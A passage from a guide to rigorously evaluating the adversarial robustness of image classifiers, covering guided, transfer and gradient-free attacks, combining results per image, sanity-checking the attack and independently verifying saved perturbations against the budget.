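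3. **Use the guide's output as a reference.** Run the version of CAG modelled on GAMA, which first moves the target's output away from the guide's and then finishes on the margin. Try the KL divergence in both orders and the squared distance between logits, since the target learned to make those quantities small.

4. **Transfer perturbations from related networks.** The guide, the targets from the other seeds and a PGD-trained network can all serve as source models. Then use each transferred perturbation as a starting point for white-box PGD on the target, which may reach places that random starts miss.

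5. **Run attacks that need no gradients.** Square Attack and the boundary attack are suitable, and they need to run only on the images that have survived so far. If they fool many images that PGD couldn't, the gradients are misleading and the tester should go back to the second step with a different loss.

6. **Take the worst case for each image.** Combine the results of all the attacks as AutoAttack does with its own four. Running the cheap attacks first saves a lot of time. If PGD leaves 5,700 of 10,000 images standing, the slower attacks can ignore the other 4,300.

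7. **Test the attack itself.** To find out whether the attack works, the tester needs a case in which an adversarial example certainly exists. Zimmermann and colleagues described a way to build one in 2022. Take a test image and choose a random permitted image at the edge of the budget. Keep the target's internal layers and replace its last layer with a small classifier that separates the chosen image from many others well inside the budget. An attack on this altered network has something to find. If it succeeds on 99 of 100 such networks, its failures on the real target mean something, but if it succeeds on 60, they mean very little. Random guessing should rarely succeed, or the test is too easy. As a second check, the attack should bring the public TRADES network down to about 53%.

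8. **Check the saved images with a separate script.** Save every perturbed image and have a second person write a short program that shares no code with the attack. It should load the original images from the dataset, confirm that no pixel has moved by more than the budget or left the range from 0 to 1, and classify the saved images again. AutoAttack already prints the largest perturbation it used, which is 0.03137 in the RobustBench tutorial. A separate check would also have caught the budget error in the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere". The file format matters too. With a budget of 0.031, a pixel stored as a whole number can move by only seven levels, because eight would be 0.0314. Rounding an image when saving it can therefore push it over the limit, so the images should be stored as decimals.
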